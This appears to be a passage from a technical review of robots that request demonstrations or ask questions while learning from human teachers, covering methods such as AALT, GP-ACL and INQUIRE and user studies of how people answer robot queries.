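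A noisy teacher affects each rule differently. If the variance of the teacher's noise on one task is 4 instead of 1, the first demonstration of that task provides only 0.16 bits of information instead of 0.50. An ideal version of AMF would request a task with noise variance 1 three times before a demonstration of the noisier task became equally informative. It would then request the noisier task too, because it can still learn by averaging over many demonstrations. The practical formula uses one noise level for all tasks, so it cannot account for this difference. With a neural network, noise could even lead the learner to request a task more often, since inconsistent actions keep the prediction error high and make the loss gradients larger.

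Kulak and Calinon's epistemic score should keep the learner from endlessly requesting demonstrations for a goal where the teacher is merely inconsistent. But the score still includes the variation in the teacher's movements, so scattered demonstrations raise it at first, and it falls as more arrive.

Noise affects CLIC's choices only through its effect on learning. If noisy demonstrations slow the learner down, it focuses less on that object. But if they make it worse, the absolute value makes the loss look like progress, and the learner imitates the same object more. These predictions follow from the formulas but still need testing, because none of these experiments deliberately made the teacher noisier on some tasks than on others.

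## Asking for a demonstration between a chosen start and goal

AMF requests demonstrations of whole tasks, even if the robot is missing only a short part of one. Suppose a robot arm fetches coloured canisters from a cabinet. It can complete a certain order when the left side of the cabinet is open, but not when another canister blocks that side. The robot only needs to be shown how to move the blocking canister. To ask for this, it has to specify where the demonstration starts and ends.

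*Missing Bridges* presents AALT (Adaptive Agents via Latent Topologies), a learner that requests short connecting demonstrations, called *bridges*. It chooses the bridge that should most increase the share of its tasks it can complete.

### Why robots fail to combine demonstrations

Suppose one demonstration leads from the hall to the kitchen and another from the kitchen to the garden. Together they cover the route from the hall to the garden, but Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* that a cloned policy that takes the goal as an extra input often can't follow it. Training pairs each state with a goal from later in the same demonstration, so the policy never practises leaving the hall for the garden.

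Large robot models have a similar problem. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Scene, Different Task* that VLAs often struggle with new combinations of skills even when the demonstrations cover every skill. A robot that has learned to put a yellow cube on a yellow plate and a green cube on a green plate may fail to put the yellow cube on the green plate. One possible reason is that the camera image alone is often enough to identify the demonstrated task, so the policy learns to rely on the image instead of the instruction.

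Both groups change the training so that the policy makes better use of existing demonstrations. In *Zero-shot Imitation Learning by Latent Topology Mapping*, Jacobson and Xue (2026) instead build an explicit map of how the demonstrations connect. The points on this map are *hubs*, places where demonstrations converge, diverge, start or end. For example, a hallway junction is a hub if several demonstrations enter it from different rooms or leave it through different doors. An arrow, or *edge*, joins one hub to another if some demonstration goes directly from the first to the second.

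To reach a new goal, the robot plans a route along these edges and uses a learned policy for each one. In a simulated maze with keys and locked doors, this method completed 55% of the tasks it had not seen demonstrated, while the best competing method completed 6%. Successful plans replaced roughly 250 to 280 single actions with about 33 steps between hubs. AALT adds the ability to ask for a missing edge, which this robot could not do.

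### How AALT scores a missing edge

AALT builds its map from camera images. A neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers. The network is trained partly to predict the effects of actions, which helps it distinguish shelves that look alike but allow different moves. AALT then groups similar lists and looks for hubs among the groups.

Each edge $e$ has a reliability $r_e$, the estimated chance that the robot can carry out the edge's behaviour. AALT calculates it from past successes and failures, plus a starting count of each. With starting counts of eight successes and two failures, a new edge has a reliability of 0.8, and two successful attempts raise it to 10/12, or about 0.83.

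A route works only if every edge on it works, so AALT multiplies their reliabilities. The score for a task with start $s$ and goal $g$ is that of the best available route:

$$R(s,g) = \max_{P:\, s \to g}\ \prod_{e \in P} r_e.$$

If there is no route, the score is zero. *Connectivity* $C$ is the average of $R$ over all the tasks the robot may face, weighted by how often they occur. For every missing edge, AALT calculates how much connectivity would rise if the edge were there:

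$$\Delta(e) = C(\text{map with } e) - C(\text{map}).$$

The learner requests a demonstration of the edge with the largest gain by showing the teacher a stored example of each end. Once it has the demonstration, it retrains its policy and recalculates the gains. It stops when the largest gain falls below a threshold.

Multiplying edge reliabilities favours short routes. A route of five edges, each with a reliability of 0.9, scores 0.59, so AALT would choose a single edge with a reliability of 0.7 instead. Jacobson and Xue's earlier method scores a route mainly by its least likely step, so if these figures were its step probabilities, it would usually choose the longer route. Multiplying the reliabilities also assumes that failures on different edges are independent.

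### An example with five hubs

Suppose the cabinet has two starting layouts, A and B, and the robot has to complete order X or order Y from each. All four tasks are equally common. Hub H is a cabinet with a clear path to everything the robot needs. The robot has already learned four edges:

- A to B, with a reliability of 0.9.
- B to X, with a reliability of 0.5.
- H to X, with a reliability of 0.9.
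- H to Y, with a reliability of 0.8.

The robot can take the first two edges to get from A to X, with a score of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. It has no route to Y from either layout, and no route to H. Connectivity is therefore (0.45 + 0 + 0.50 + 0)/4, or about 0.24. A new edge starts with a reliability of 0.8.

| New edge | A to X | A to Y | B to X | B to Y | Connectivity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
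| None | 0.45 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 | – |
| B to H | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| B to Y | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| A to H | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| A to Y | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| A to X | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

AALT would request a demonstration from B to H, which does not complete any order by itself but improves all four tasks. The best remaining edge would then be B to Y, but its gain of 0.076 is just below the threshold of 0.08 used in the experiment described below, so AALT would stop after one demonstration.

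The example also shows two gaps in the rule. Every new edge gets the same initial reliability, so a ten-move demonstration scores the same as a one-move demonstration if both connect the same hubs. AALT also considers only missing edges, so it can't ask for a second demonstration of B to X, even though the robot fails there half the time.

### Connectivity and information

Jacobson, Qureshi and Xue relate their rule to information gain, but about which tasks are reachable instead of about the expert's actions. Let $p_e$ be the probability that the teacher can provide bridge $e$ at all. If every learned edge works perfectly, the information gain is

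$$\mathrm{Ent}(p_e)\,\Delta(e),$$

where $\mathrm{Ent}(p_e)$ is the entropy of the teacher's answer, which is either a demonstration or a reply that none is possible. If edges can fail, this product is a lower bound on the information gain.

The two quantities can rank bridges differently. Suppose one bridge has a connectivity gain of 0.4 and a 95% chance that the teacher can provide it, while another has a gain of 0.2 and a 50% chance. The entropies are 0.29 and 1 bit, so the information gains are about 0.11 and 0.20. A robot that maximized information gain would request the second bridge, although the first would almost certainly help it more. A bridge that the teacher can certainly provide has an information gain of zero.

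AALT avoids this mistake by leaving out the entropy, but it also leaves out $p_e$. Multiplying the gain by $p_e$ would give 0.38 and 0.10 here, and would make the robot less likely to request bridges that the teacher probably can't provide.

### Fetching canisters in 72 tasks

The experiment used a simulated arm in front of a cabinet with 15 canisters. Two of the canisters, the guards, stand in two of three front positions and leave the left, centre or right of the cabinet open. The guards can also be swapped, which gives six layouts. There are twelve orders, each for three canisters in a set sequence, so the robot faces 72 tasks across the six layouts.

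The first 24 demonstrations, with 196 moves in total, covered each order only from the two layouts that already gave access to its side of the cabinet. The robot had therefore seen every layout and every order, but not the other 48 combinations of the two. The teacher was a planning program that could demonstrate a complete task or a bridge between two given states.

| What the learner requested | How it chose | Used the map | Tasks solved at first | Solved at the end | Demonstrations | Moves demonstrated |
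|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | Connectivity (AALT) | Yes | 42 | 100% | 3 | 5 |
| Bridges | At random | Yes | 42 | 88.6% | 20 | 98 |
| Bridges | Information gain | Yes | 42 | 82.5% | 20 | 119 |
| Complete tasks | Information gain (AMF) | No | 33 | 46.9% | 20 | 172 |

The figures are averages over five runs. AALT's three demonstrations were two, one and two moves long, and raised the number of tasks it solved from 42 to 54, then 64, then 72. Six of the 30 newly solved tasks needed two of the new bridges.

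A single move can help so much because it can turn one starting layout into another. If the guards block the centre and right, for example, moving the centre guard to the left opens the centre. The robot can then use everything it has learned from the layout with an open centre.

### The map, the short requests and the selection rule

Before making any requests, all the learners had the same 24 demonstrations. The learners with the map solved 42 tasks, at least 18 of which no one had demonstrated, while the learner without it solved 33. The nine-task difference therefore comes from the map and the policy that follows it.

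Over the next 20 demonstrations, the learner that requested complete tasks gained less than one task on average, while the one that used information gain to choose bridges gained about 17. The shorter requests may not fully explain the difference, because only the second learner could connect its new demonstrations to old ones through the map. Testing a learner that requests complete tasks and adds them to the map would separate the two effects.

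The complete-task learner had other disadvantages. It repeated an earlier request in 49 of its 100 queries across the five runs, whereas the other learners removed each bridge from the list once they had it. It also lost the ability to solve eight tasks it could solve at the start. The experiment replayed all the demonstrations instead of using the safeguard against forgetting that Bagatella and colleagues built into AMF, so 46.9% may understate what the original method could do.

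The three learners that requested bridges make a cleaner comparison because they used the same map, type of policy and candidates, and differed only in their selection rule. AALT's rule clearly needed fewer demonstrations. It solved all 72 tasks with three, while random choice left about eight unsolved after 20.

Random choice also did better than information gain, by 88.6% to 82.5%. This difference could easily be due to chance, since there were only five runs and random choice had a standard deviation of almost ten points. But the experiment provides no evidence that reducing uncertainty about the teacher's actions is a good way to choose bridges.

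The reason may be that a long demonstration can contain many uncertain actions, and therefore a lot of information, but gives other tasks few new routes if it ends at a completed order. Of the 100 bridges that the learner chose by information gain over the five runs, 67 led straight to a completed order. These averaged almost eight moves, and the learner solved 19 fewer tasks in total after them than before. Another 21 led to one of the starting layouts. These averaged 1.4 moves and were followed by a total gain of 98 solved tasks.

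At the end, this learner still had no route for about eight tasks on average, and for about four more, it had a route but failed to carry it out. With random choice, both numbers were about four. More practice with existing behaviours would therefore have fixed only some of the failures.

### Where AALT would struggle

This is one simulated domain, and its tasks suit AALT unusually well. The orders fall into three groups, each group has matching layouts, and moving a guard once or twice changes one layout into another. If the tasks had little in common, each bridge would help with only a few of them.

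The movements were also easy to carry out. If the path was clear, the simulator transferred the canister to its new place without modelling the grip or the arm's path. It also ruled out invalid moves before the policy chose one. A real arm would fail more often, and the chance of failure grows with each edge in a route. A route of ten edges, each with a reliability of 0.95, has only a 60% chance of succeeding.

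The threshold of 0.08 happened to suit these tasks. If all 72 tasks count equally, the threshold equals 5.8 tasks, so AALT would not request a bridge that made five impossible tasks perfectly reliable. The last bridge it requested added eight tasks. All five runs seem to have shared the same initial map and varied only the later training, so AALT's perfect score in every run does not show how well it would do with a worse initial map.

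A less accurate map could cause serious problems. If AALT merges two states that allow different moves, it may plan a route that the robot cannot follow. If it separates two equivalent states, it may request a bridge the robot doesn't need. AALT also cannot propose new hubs in the middle of a task, so the first demonstrations must contain useful ones.

At some hubs, what the robot can do next depends on what it did earlier. In Jacobson and Xue's maze, whether the robot can open a door depends on which key it picked up, so their planner takes the sequence of previous hubs into account. AALT gives an edge the same reliability regardless of which hubs the robot visited before. This works for the cabinet because the image shows where every canister is.

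AALT also chooses one bridge at a time. If a route has two gaps, filling either one alone may add nothing, in which case both bridges score zero. AALT can sometimes avoid this by requesting one longer bridge across both gaps, but it may then miss shorter pieces that it could have reused elsewhere.

Ke, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability Maximization in Uncertain Graphs*, studied the related problem of adding a fixed number of connections to an unreliable network. In one of their examples, the best single connection is not part of the best pair, so choosing one at a time gives a 47% chance of reaching the destination, while the best pair gives 54%. They prove that choosing one connection at a time has no general guarantee in their setting. On a real network, it did about as well as their own methods but took 4.7 days to choose ten connections. These results do not carry over directly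 to AALT, because they count every path between two points, whereas AALT counts only the best path and averages over many tasks. Looking several requests ahead would help AALT with gaps that come in pairs, but would require more computation.

### Choosing endpoints that reveal an obstacle

A learner can also choose a start and goal for what lies between them. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2026), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, use such queries to learn a constraint that the expert knows and the robot does not, such as the outline of a region to avoid. Their algorithm, GP-ACL, chooses the start and goal so that the expert's path is likely to run along a part of the outline that the robot is unsure about.

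Suppose the region is a pond and the robot knows only its southern shore. If it asks someone to walk between two points in the field to the south, the person walks straight and the robot learns nothing new about the shore. But if it picks points close to the water, north-west and north-east of the pond, the person has to follow the northern shore.

GP-ACL repeats four steps:

1. It looks for points where the expert's path touches the boundary. It assumes that the expert moves as directly and smoothly as possible. If the known limits on movement can't explain a bend in the path, it concludes that the unknown boundary caused it. The bend also indicates which way the boundary faces.
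2. It fits a Gaussian process to these contact points. The process describes a function $g$ that is positive inside the forbidden region and zero on its boundary. The algorithm draws several versions $\hat g$ that fit the data, each of which is a possible outline.
3. For each outline, it finds the boundary point $\kappa$ where the model is most uncertain.
4. It places the start and goal so that a direct path between them should press against that point.

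With $D$ as the data so far, the third step is

$$\kappa^* = \arg\max_{\kappa}\ \mathrm{Var}\big[g(\kappa) \mid D\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat g(\kappa) = 0.$$

Maeda's reaching robot also asked for demonstrations where a Gaussian process was most uncertain. GP-ACL further requires the point to lie on a possible boundary, because the robot doesn't need to know exactly how far inside the pond a point is.

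In the fourth step, the algorithm requests two demonstrations because it doesn't know whether the boundary bulges outwards or curves inwards. For the first case, it draws a line just inside the region, parallel to the boundary at the chosen point, and takes the nearest safe point on either side. For the second, it searches along a line at right angles to the boundary. Most endpoints count as safe if the model estimates at least a 55% chance that they lie outside the region and they are a small margin away from the sampled outline, so a teacher will sometimes receive a start or goal that is impossible to use.

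Qiu and colleagues tested how well the robot could classify random points as safe or forbidden. The table gives the share it got wrong.

| Simulated system | Chosen endpoints | Random endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled vehicle, three regions | 0–0.4% | 0.9–5.1% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped region | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Point mass in three dimensions | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Point mass in two dimensions, four regions | 0.4–2.4% | 1.0–3.5% |

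Both methods look accurate because most points lie far from the boundary and are easy to classify, so their errors are more informative. For the quadcopter, choosing the endpoints removed about six-sevenths of the errors. The advantage was smallest for a rectangle, with an error rate of 2.4% against 3.1%, perhaps because a smooth model fits corners poorly.

The Qiu team also tried the method on a seven-jointed arm, both in simulation and with a physical obstacle. They report better maps of the forbidden region in these tests but give no accuracy figures, because a seven-dimensional space is difficult to sample.

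An optimiser produced the demonstrations in the simulations, so the expert behaved exactly as the robot assumed. But people often leave some room around an obstacle. GP-ACL would treat the bend in their path as contact with the obstacle and place the boundary too far out. Choosing better endpoints would not correct that error.

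## Choosing a form of question that people can answer

The teacher in the cabinet experiment was a planning program, which could supply a short bridge as easily as a whole task. A person may find one request easy and another confusing or tiresome, even if both would teach the robot just as much. Cakmak and Thomaz studied this in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (2012), where a humanoid robot, Simon, asked people three kinds of question about kitchen skills.

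| Form of query | Example | What the robot chooses | What the teacher supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label query | Simon pours cereal and asks, "Can I pour cereal like this?" | A whole movement | Yes or no |
| Demonstration query | Simon moves its hand to a new position and asks, "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | A starting position | A whole movement |
| Feature query | Simon holds a bottle at several heights and asks, "Can I pour at different heights?" | An aspect of the task | Yes or no |

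A label query picks a point in the policy space, because the robot proposes a complete movement. Simon's teacher says only whether the movement was right, whereas the labels from the experts in Judah's work named the correct action. A demonstration query resembles the request to see a drill grasped from a chosen place. A feature query asks about a whole dimension, such as height, rather than a point in any space.

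### What each answer tells the robot

*Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011) divides a skill into a region where it can start, a rule for moving the hand, and a region where it can end. A demonstration of pouring recorded at 200 moments gives the robot 199 examples of how to move, but only one example each of a valid start and a valid end. If the robot is unsure only about where it can start, most of the recording is of little use. It could learn as much about valid starts from one question, by moving its hand somewhere and asking whether pouring can begin there.

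The answer to a feature query covers many positions. If the robot asks whether height matters at the start of pouring and the teacher says no, the robot can extend the region of valid starts upwards and downwards, then check the result with a single label query far from any demonstration. If the teacher says height matters at the end of pouring, the robot should ask about positions only slightly higher or lower than those it has seen, where it is likely to find the limit quickly.

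When the teacher answers yes to a label query, the robot gains another demonstration, possibly one that the teacher would never have given. Simon once poured cereal from a direction that none of the participants had shown, probably because it is hard to guide the arm into that pose. A no is less useful, since one bad moment can spoil an otherwise fine movement. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest performing the movement in segments and asking after each one. The robot also has to carry out a bad movement before anyone can reject it, and may spill the cereal.

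### What people ask when they are learning

To find out which questions come naturally, Cakmak and Thomaz had 12 people learn four tasks from videos. The tasks were abstract versions of everyday ones, such as making a sandwich from coloured circles, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. For each task, participants watched two demonstrations, asked at least three questions and then performed it twice with the objects in new positions. Each person asked roughly 41 questions in about 25 minutes.

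Feature queries made up 82% of the questions, label queries 14% and demonstration queries 4%. Most (81%) were yes-or-no questions. People often used their hands to make a feature clear, for instance by gripping a block in several ways while asking whether the grip mattered. They did this more when learning a movement than when learning a goal, presumably because movements are harder to describe.

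The setting favoured feature queries. Participants could replay the videos as often as they liked, so they had little need for another demonstration, and the experimenter could understand any question they put into words. Before a robot can ask about a feature, it must represent that feature in a way that a person can recognise.

### How people responded to Simon

In the second study, 18 people taught Simon to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour soda by guiding its arm. They gave two demonstrations of each skill and then answered two questions about it. At the end, they ranked the three forms of question.

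| Result | Label query | Demonstration query | Feature query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who ranked it smartest | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Participants who ranked it least smart | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Participants who ranked it easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Participants who ranked it hardest to answer | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Average time Simon took to ask | 14.1 s | 7.4 s | 9.6 s |
| Average time people took to answer | 3.3 s | 24.1 s | 7.2 s |

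Only the ranking for smartness was clear ($p$ = 0.001). The differences in ease could be chance ($p$ = 0.21), and participants did not agree on which form gave the robot the most information ($p$ = 0.94). Asking and answering took about 17 seconds in total for a label or feature query and 31 seconds for a demonstration query. The teacher only has to watch during a label query, but the robot has to perform the whole movement first, which makes the query much slower.

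The 7.2-second average for feature queries includes a few cases in which the experimenter had to repeat the question because participants did not understand it. Without these cases, the average was 4.1 seconds. These participants were not native English speakers, but they had no such trouble with label queries.

The study tested each form with only one skill and two questions, so the rankings may partly reflect those particular questions. In one of the label queries, for example, Simon deliberately tipped the cereal box too early. The researchers also wrote the questions in advance, and Simon did not learn from the answers. The study therefore measures how people respond to each form, but not how quickly a robot learns from it.

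### Informative questions that are hard to answer

A robot may need to ask about a variable that has no everyday name, such as the rotation of its hand around one axis. The robot Simon avoided having to name the variable by holding the bottle at several angles while it asked. Even a clear question can get an incomplete answer. One participant approved a way of pouring cereal, then wrote in the questionnaire that it would work only with a full box. Cakmak and Thomaz therefore recommend that robots also learn to understand answers such as "sometimes".

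Other questions are hard because the right answer is a close call. Suppose a robot has two equally likely theories of what the teacher wants, and tries to decide between them by showing the teacher two movements and asking which is better. The information gain is the entropy of the answer minus the entropy that would remain if the robot knew what the teacher wants. If the movements differ clearly, the teacher might pick the one that fits their wishes 95% of the time. The robot can't predict the answer, so the first entropy is 1 bit. The second is only 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits. If the movements are almost identical, the teacher might pick the better one only 55% of the time. The answer is just as unpredictable, but the gain is less than 0.01 bits because the teacher is nearly guessing. A rule that scored questions only by how unpredictable their answers are would rate the two equally.

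*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) uses information gain to balance how much the robot would learn from a correct answer against the person's ability to give it confidently. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) cites earlier findings that difficult questions frustrate people and that people want to be able to express uncertainty. But information gain accounts only for the kind of difficulty included in the robot's model of the teacher, so it would not have predicted that some people would misunderstand Simon's feature queries. According to *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), questions that a robot chooses purely to improve its own learning often mislead or confuse people.

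### Letting the teacher decide when questions come

Easy questions can still annoy people if there are too many. In user studies from 2010, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz found that people disliked interacting with a robot that asked questions constantly. Teachers also sometimes ignored a robot's questions, particularly ones they considered bad, so a learner cannot assume it will get an answer.

They proposed fixing this by letting the teacher trigger the questions. Simon's teacher, for example, stepped back after two demonstrations and said, "Do you have any questions?" The teacher decides when the robot asks and the robot decides what to ask, whereas in SGIM-IM the robot controlled only the timing. However, a teacher who can't see how unsure the robot is may invite questions too late or stop inviting them too early.

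### Learners that choose the form

If a person will tolerate only a limited number of questions, the robot should choose the form of each one carefully. *Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries* (Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova, 2018) describes a learner that must recognise main dishes, snacks, fruit and drinks. It has 90 measurements for each object, many of them irrelevant, such as the positions of the robot's own joints. It can ask for an example of a category, ask what a particular object is, or ask which measurements matter. It asks about measurements only once, since the answer should not change.

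Before each question, the learner simulates the possible answers and retrains its classifiers on each of them. It scores the resulting state $s'$ by $U(s')$, which is high if the classifiers clearly separate likely from unlikely examples and the training data cover all categories evenly. The expected score of a question $a$ is

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid a)\, U(s').$$

The learner asks the question with the highest expected score, but only if that score exceeds the score of its current state. Otherwise, it asks nothing.

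Bullard and colleagues compared this learner with others that followed fixed rules, all of which began by asking which measurements mattered. In a lunchbox-packing task, all these learners' accuracy levelled off after about 20 questions. Learners that asked only for examples or only about particular objects took about 40 questions to level off, and were still less accurate. One of the rule-based learners asked that first question once and then received examples passively, yet it did better than the learner that chose every object itself. A learner that picked the form of its questions at random also improved sharply once it happened to ask which measurements mattered.

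In a second task, objects changed as someone prepared lunch, with pasta moving from a box to a pot to a bowl. When the scene changed at every turn, the learner that could stay silent did about as well as the rule-based ones. When the scene changed only every 20 turns, that learner did significantly better than all the others. It spread its 60 questions over 374 turns, while the others used theirs up in the first 60 turns, often on objects they had just asked about. Asking less often can therefore help the robot as well as the teacher.

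The teacher was one of the researchers, who probably knew which measurements were useful. An ordinary user might choose worse ones. The learner's score also ignored the teacher's effort. Between a third and a half of its questions were requests for examples, and giving an example takes more work than naming an object.

### Imitating someone who asks well

In *Active Learning within Constrained Environments through Imitation of an Expert Questioner*, Bullard, Schroecker and Chernova (2019) added the remaining time, the use of the question budget and the time since the last question to the score. Setting the weights of all seven criteria by hand would be difficult, so one of the researchers demonstrated three questioning sessions. The learner then used imitation learning to find weights that would make its own sessions resemble them.

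The expert had 30 turns and a budget of 15 units. Asking for an example or for features used 2 units, asking about one object used 1, and staying silent used none. Bullard and colleagues then tested the learner with budgets of 25 and 500 units, each with 40 and 150 turns. It beat all the earlier strategies in three of these four combinations. With 25 units and 150 turns, it only matched a version that ignored time and budget.

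With a large budget and plenty of time, the learner asked 134 questions in 150 turns in one run, while two other learners that could stay silent asked 22 and 9. Asking more explains much of its lead over those two. It doesn't explain all of the learner's success, because a simpler learner that asked about an object at every turn did worse. A human teacher might well object to 134 questions. The learner's budget put almost no penalty on asking, so a budget for use with people would have to reflect the teacher's patience as well as the time available.

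### Weighing information against cost

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) puts four forms of question on a common scale. The robot can request a demonstration, a correction of its own movement, a choice between two movements or a yes-or-no verdict on one. Each answer divides a set of possible movements into accepted and rejected ones. For example, a demonstration accepts one movement over all the alternatives, while a choice between two rejects only the movement not chosen. The robot can therefore calculate how much each form would reveal about the teacher's wishes.

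To account for effort, INQUIRE picks the form $i$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{G_i}{\log \lambda_i},$$

where $G_i$ is the information gain of the best question of that form and $\lambda_i$ is its cost. Fitzgerald and colleagues set the cost at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a choice and 5 for a verdict.

The logarithm makes these differences much smaller. A demonstration costs four times as much as a verdict, but the robot chooses it if it provides more than about 1.9 times as much information. Suppose a demonstration would provide 1.5 bits and a verdict 0.6. Using natural logarithms, the scores are 0.50 and 0.37, so the robot requests the demonstration. Dividing by the costs themselves would give 0.075 and 0.12, and the robot would request the verdict.

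Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated problems, including landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza. When all forms of question were assumed to take the teacher the same effort, it usually requested one demonstration and then switched to asking the teacher to choose between movements. When the forms were assumed to take different amounts of effort, it asked for more verdicts. On average across the problems, it learned better than robots restricted to one form and a robot that always began with three demonstrations. Its advantage was clearest when every question had to start from the same situation, so a second demonstration would largely repeat the first.

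A program answered all the questions, so these results do not show that people would find the mixture easier. INQUIRE also assumes that answers of every form are equally reliable. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that a clumsy demonstration may still be good enough to complete the task, whereas a mistaken yes or no can give the robot the opposite of the correct information. The costs are also only examples. Simon's teachers took about seven times as long to give a demonstration as to answer a label query.

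### What newer user studies found

User studies from 2026 support the older findings about guidance and timing but offer little evidence that a robot's questions reduce the total effort of teaching.

Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used smart glasses in *EgoAsk* to let a household robot see what its user was doing and ask about the objects, such as who owns a cup. Eighteen people each tidied away three sets of five objects. For one set they chose what to tell the robot, for another they answered its questions while they worked, and for the remaining set they answered its questions afterwards. They rated how burdensome each arrangement was from 1 (least) to 7 (most).

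| Burden | User decided what to teach | Robot asked afterwards | Robot asked during the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Working out what the robot still needed to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they had handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

The robot's questions clearly made it easier for people to know what to teach, and asking during the work meant they didn't have to remember what they had done. The evidence that asking during the work also interrupted them more is weaker, because the overall comparison was not significant ($p$ = 0.096). Eleven people preferred questions during the work, five preferred them afterwards and two preferred to decide for themselves.

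The robot asked at most three questions per object, so this is consistent with the finding that people dislike constant questions. One participant still wanted a way to pause the questions when busy, and others preferred to answer at the end. Letting people postpone questions may give them enough control without requiring them to invite each one. Hu and colleagues did not check whether the robot had learned the right facts.

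Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, combined a feature query with a request for a demonstration. If a teacher carries a mug past a laptop at varying distances, a robot cannot tell whether distance doesn't matter or the teacher was concentrating on something else. Their robot looks for features that vary more than they would if the teacher were controlling them. It then names the neglected feature and asks for demonstrations that account for it.

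Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The researchers chose the named feature in advance, so the study tested the question but not the robot's ability to find the gap. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result, new demonstrations improved the robot's behaviour by 0.021 when it had named the feature. They made it worse by 0.018 when it only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned.

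Much of this benefit came from how the robot used the demonstrations. Because it had named a feature, it treated the new demonstrations as strong evidence about that feature and weak evidence about the others. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations made its behaviour worse by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. So a question can help the robot interpret the answer, as well as influence what the teacher shows.

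Naming the feature did not significantly reduce workload. Five people preferred it, five preferred to see the robot's attempt first, and two preferred no guidance. In Hou and Eiben's study, by contrast, people found teaching much less demanding when the robot chose the starting positions. Without that help, they had to think of 60 positions themselves, whereas Merker's participants gave only three demonstrations per task and had just been reminded of every goal. Questions probably save the most effort when deciding what to teach is a large part of the work.

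People can also misjudge what a robot learns from their answers. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots and found that teachers infer learning from visible behaviour. In some studies, scripted movements and glances led people to adjust their demonstrations for a robot that was learning nothing. One of Simon's teachers took its feature queries as proof that it understood the task at a high level, although the researchers had written the queries. Hu's robot did store the answers, but one participant complained that it said it had remembered them without saying what it had remembered.

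## How the queried space changes the number of demonstrations

The work a robot gives its teacher depends on how long each answer takes and how many answers the robot needs. The number of answers depends heavily on the space from which the robot picks its queries. The experiments used different robots and tasks, which makes this effect hard to see. The comparison is easier with an invented robot arm that moves a mug across a kitchen counter in movements of 100 steps. All figures for this arm are illustrative.

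### Two coordinates or fourteen parameters

Like the throwing arm, this arm has 14 parameters per movement. The outcome is the mug's final position, which has two coordinates. Suppose the mug always starts in the same place and ten levels for each parameter and coordinate are precise enough. The counter then has 10 × 10 = 100 cells, while the space of movements has $10^{14}$. Doubling the precision multiplies the number of counter cells by 4 and the number of movement cells by 16,384.

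A robot that asked the teacher to judge one movement from every cell of the movement space would never finish. If it instead names a point on the counter and the teacher supplies the movement, 100 demonstrations are enough, because the robot needs only one adequate movement for each point and can ignore the rest.

However, comparing 100 with $10^{14}$ exaggerates the saving, because a robot does not need to try every movement. A robot practising alone would reach every cell within a few hundred attempts if random movements spread the mug evenly over the counter, but it would need a few hundred million if only one in a million left the mug standing. A teacher who already knows how to carry a mug spares the robot this search. This is why, in Nguyen and Oudeyer's experiment, help mattered less for throwing than for placing, which is harder.

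The teacher must also be able to produce the outcome on request. A teacher can easily set a mug down on a chosen square, but may need several attempts to slide it there.

### One hundred contexts

Now suppose the mug always goes to the same coaster but is equally likely to start in any of the 100 cells. If each demonstration teaches the robot about one cell only, a robot that chooses the context needs 100 demonstrations. A teacher who starts from wherever the mug happens to be will repeat some cells. Once the robot has seen $k$ contexts, the next one is new with probability $(100-k)/100$, so a new one takes $100/(100-k)$ demonstrations on average. The total is

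$$\sum_{k=0}^{99}\frac{100}{100-k} = 100\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{100}\right) \approx 519.$$

The last few contexts account for most of this. The first 50 take about 69 demonstrations, while the last one alone takes 100 on average. If 90 contexts are enough, the robot needs about 226 random demonstrations or 90 chosen ones, so choosing reduces the number of demonstrations by a factor of 2.5 instead of 5.2. The factor for complete coverage grows slowly with the number of contexts and is only 9.8 for 10,000 contexts.

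A teacher working through a list of the 100 cells would also need 100 demonstrations, so this saving doesn't require a robot that asks questions. Letting the robot choose helps when earlier data cover the cells unevenly, or when nobody knows how far a demonstration generalises. If each demonstration also taught the robot about the eight surrounding cells, 16 well-placed ones would cover the whole counter. A robot with a good estimate of its uncertainty could discover this and stop early, while a teacher following the list would give all 100.

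### Shared segments and single steps

Ten starting places and ten destinations make 100 pairs to learn. Suppose every route can pass through one shared state, with the arm holding the mug above the middle of the counter. Ten short demonstrations lead into that state and ten lead out, so 20 cover all the pairs. In general, $m$ starting places and $g$ destinations need $m+g$ short demonstrations instead of $m \times g$ whole ones.

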